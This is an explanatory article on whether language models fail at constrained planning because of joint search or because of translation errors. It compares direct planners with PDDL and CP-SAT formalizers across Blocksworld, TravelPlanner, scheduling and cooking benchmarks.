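Having a model translate the task for a solver separates search errors from translation errors. In a search error, the planner has the right constraints but doesn't find a plan that satisfies them all. In a translation error, the formal description differs from the task. Suppose a model translates the office example with one meeting room but omits the constraint that the auditor and the client can't share a slot. The solver may then put both in slot 1 and the builder in slot 2, which satisfies the formal description but not the original task.

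The number of constraints can still matter for translation, because a solver can't recover a constraint that the model left out. The independence baseline applies here too, so a model that translates each constraint correctly 99% of the time would get all of them right in 90% of tasks with ten constraints and 37% of tasks with a hundred.

Yuan and colleagues also tested an earlier solver-based method on TravelPlanner, where it succeeded on 85.0% of requests with DeepSeek-V3, 75.6% with GPT-3.5 and 33.3% with the much smaller Mistral-7B. The solver did the joint search in every case, so the gap comes from the models' work before the search. With Mistral-7B, the method returned no plan for 43% of requests.

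### What one extra sentence does

Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* that formalizers did worse overall than models that plan directly. If joint search were the main obstacle, formalizers should do better. To build their benchmark, CoPE, they wrote short constraints, averaging 16 words, and added one to each of 100 Blocksworld problems and 100 problems about finding a coin in a house.

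The constraints fall into four categories. The examples below apply to a puzzle in which a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and the original goal is to swap the red and blue blocks.

| Category | Example | Actions in the published plan |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint added | | 4 |
| Initial: changes the starting situation | All three blocks start on the table | 2 |
| Goal: changes the required result | All three blocks must end on the table | 2 |
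| Action: restricts which actions a plan may use and when | After moving red, move yellow immediately | 6 |
| State: restricts what may happen along the way | No stack may ever exceed one block | No plan exists |

The added sentence often halved the share of correct plans. Even for the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, the share fell by about 30%. The increase in the number of constraints is too small to explain these drops. Suppose a model solves a problem with ten equally difficult requirements 80% of the time. If violations are independent, an eleventh requirement of the same difficulty would lower the success rate only to 78%.

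Interaction is one possible explanation for the failures, because a rule about every stack affects the whole sequence of moves. But the examples for the initial and goal categories make the puzzle shorter, so a harder search can't explain every failure. The initial example also contradicts the original description, so the model has to treat the new sentence as replacing part of it. Huang and colleagues compared the four categories but found no decisive pattern in which were hardest.

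Direct planning did better than translation overall, both with and without the extra sentence. Many formalizer failures came from invalid syntax or from missing or incorrect definitions, before search became relevant. Translation can also involve interactions of its own, because one English sentence can require several changes that must agree with one another. To limit the height of a stack, for example, a formal description may need a new way to track height, and every action that moves a block then has to update it.

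In problems with 50 blocks, most methods did much worse, but formalizers held up better than direct planners, as we would expect if a solver helps more as the search grows. Adding a constraint removed much of that advantage, and the stronger DeepSeek formalizers lost more than half their accuracy. The solver could still handle a larger search, but the model first had to describe the new constraint correctly.

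### From 5 actions to 100

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, tested both approaches on projects in which several actions can run at once. Their largest benchmark has 600 projects with 5 to 100 actions each. Each action has a duration, and some actions must finish before others start. A plan counts as correct only if it follows every ordering requirement and finishes as early as possible.

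The experiments tested four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, as direct planners and as formalizers in two languages, PDDL2.1 and CP-SAT. PDDL2.1 describes how actions change the world over time. CP-SAT is a solver that accepts scheduling constraints directly, such as "action 4 starts after action 2 ends".

| | 5 actions | 100 actions | Average over all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planner | 96% | 5% | 39% |
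| PDDL2.1 formalizer | 13% | 0% | 5% |
| CP-SAT formalizer | above 97% | 83% | 94% |

(The paper also gives 70.5% for PDDL2.1 with five actions, but that is too high to fit the overall average.)

The planner's collapse looks like a failure to handle interacting constraints, but these projects need very little search. They have no shared equipment or staff limits, so the best schedule starts each action as soon as the last action it depends on has finished:

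$$s_j = \max_{i\ \text{before}\ j}(s_i + p_i).$$

Here $s_j$ is the start time of action $j$, and $p_i$ is the duration of an earlier action $i$. A planner can work through the actions once without reconsidering a choice, but it has to keep track of many start times and write a long answer.

The errors also suggest that length was a large part of the problem. The planner's output had the right number of actions 61% of the time, and 39% of its plans were fully correct. If all the correct plans had the right number of actions, nearly two thirds of the failures had missing or extra actions, or no readable plan. The rest had the right number of actions but broke a link or finished too late.

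In the CP-SAT results, three of the four models still scored above 94% with 100 actions, which shows that they could read and record a long list accurately. The average was 83%, so GPT-5-mini can't have scored much more than 50%. The number of constraints may therefore have limited translation far more for that model than for the others.

A second benchmark gives better evidence about coupling. Its 140 cooking tasks include limited kitchen stations, several cooks and deadlines, so the planner has to decide which cook uses which station and when. The CP-SAT formalizer averaged 98.8%, while the best direct planner reached 59.3%. On the five hardest groups of tasks, direct planners averaged between 4% and 29%, but the formalizer stayed above 96%.

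The models could translate these constraints almost perfectly, so misreading them is unlikely to explain most of the planners' failures. The planners had trouble turning the constraints into a schedule, as the coupling hypothesis predicts. But the solver also does the arithmetic and the final checking, so the result doesn't isolate joint search as the cause. Some of the failures may also have been valid schedules that took longer than necessary, since a plan had to be the fastest possible.

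### The same links in two languages

The gap between PDDL2.1 and CP-SAT shows that interactions can reappear when a model translates the problem. Both formalizers received the same projects. In CP-SAT, a link between two actions is a single constraint on their start times. In PDDL2.1, the model has to define a fact such as "step 2 is done", make step 2 produce it, require it before step 4 and include the necessary steps in the goal. If one of these parts is missing or is named inconsistently, the link may have no effect.

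CP-SAT descriptions contained 99% of the required links on average, compared with 10% for PDDL2.1. Zhang and colleagues then had the models write only a plain list of actions, durations and links, which ordinary software converted into PDDL2.1. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3%. With a correct list, accuracy was 83.9%, so the models' mistakes in reading the task lowered it by less than five percentage points. Most of the original failures came from writing the PDDL2.1 description.

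CP-SAT solved every project when given the same correct list, so every project had a solution. The remaining 16% of failures with PDDL2.1 therefore came from the conversion software, the solver or the step that reads the plan from the solver's output, not from translation errors by the model.

The comparison doesn't fully separate interaction from quantity, because PDDL2.1 requires more parts overall as well as more parts that must agree. Which language works better also depends on the task. In Huang and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, an older version of PDDL usually did much better than SMT, a more general language for constraints, probably because PDDL is closer to how people would describe moving blocks.

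### When the task changes halfway

Zhang and colleagues also changed the cooking tasks while a plan was under way, for example by adding a dish or revising the goal. When the model had to rewrite the whole description after each change, the CP-SAT formalizer's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 46.1%. Most failures came from badly formatted output or incorrect descriptions, and none from the solver running out of time.

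They then asked the model to update only the constraints that the change affected. The software kept completed actions fixed and left running actions at their original start times, and the solver rescheduled the rest. Accuracy rose to 84.5%.

The solver handled the joint search in both versions, so better search by the model can't explain the improvement. Having less to translate probably helped, which supports the idea that quantity causes translation errors. But the software also kept a record of what had already happened, so the model no longer had to reconstruct it. Some of the 38-point gain may come from that record rather than the shorter translation.
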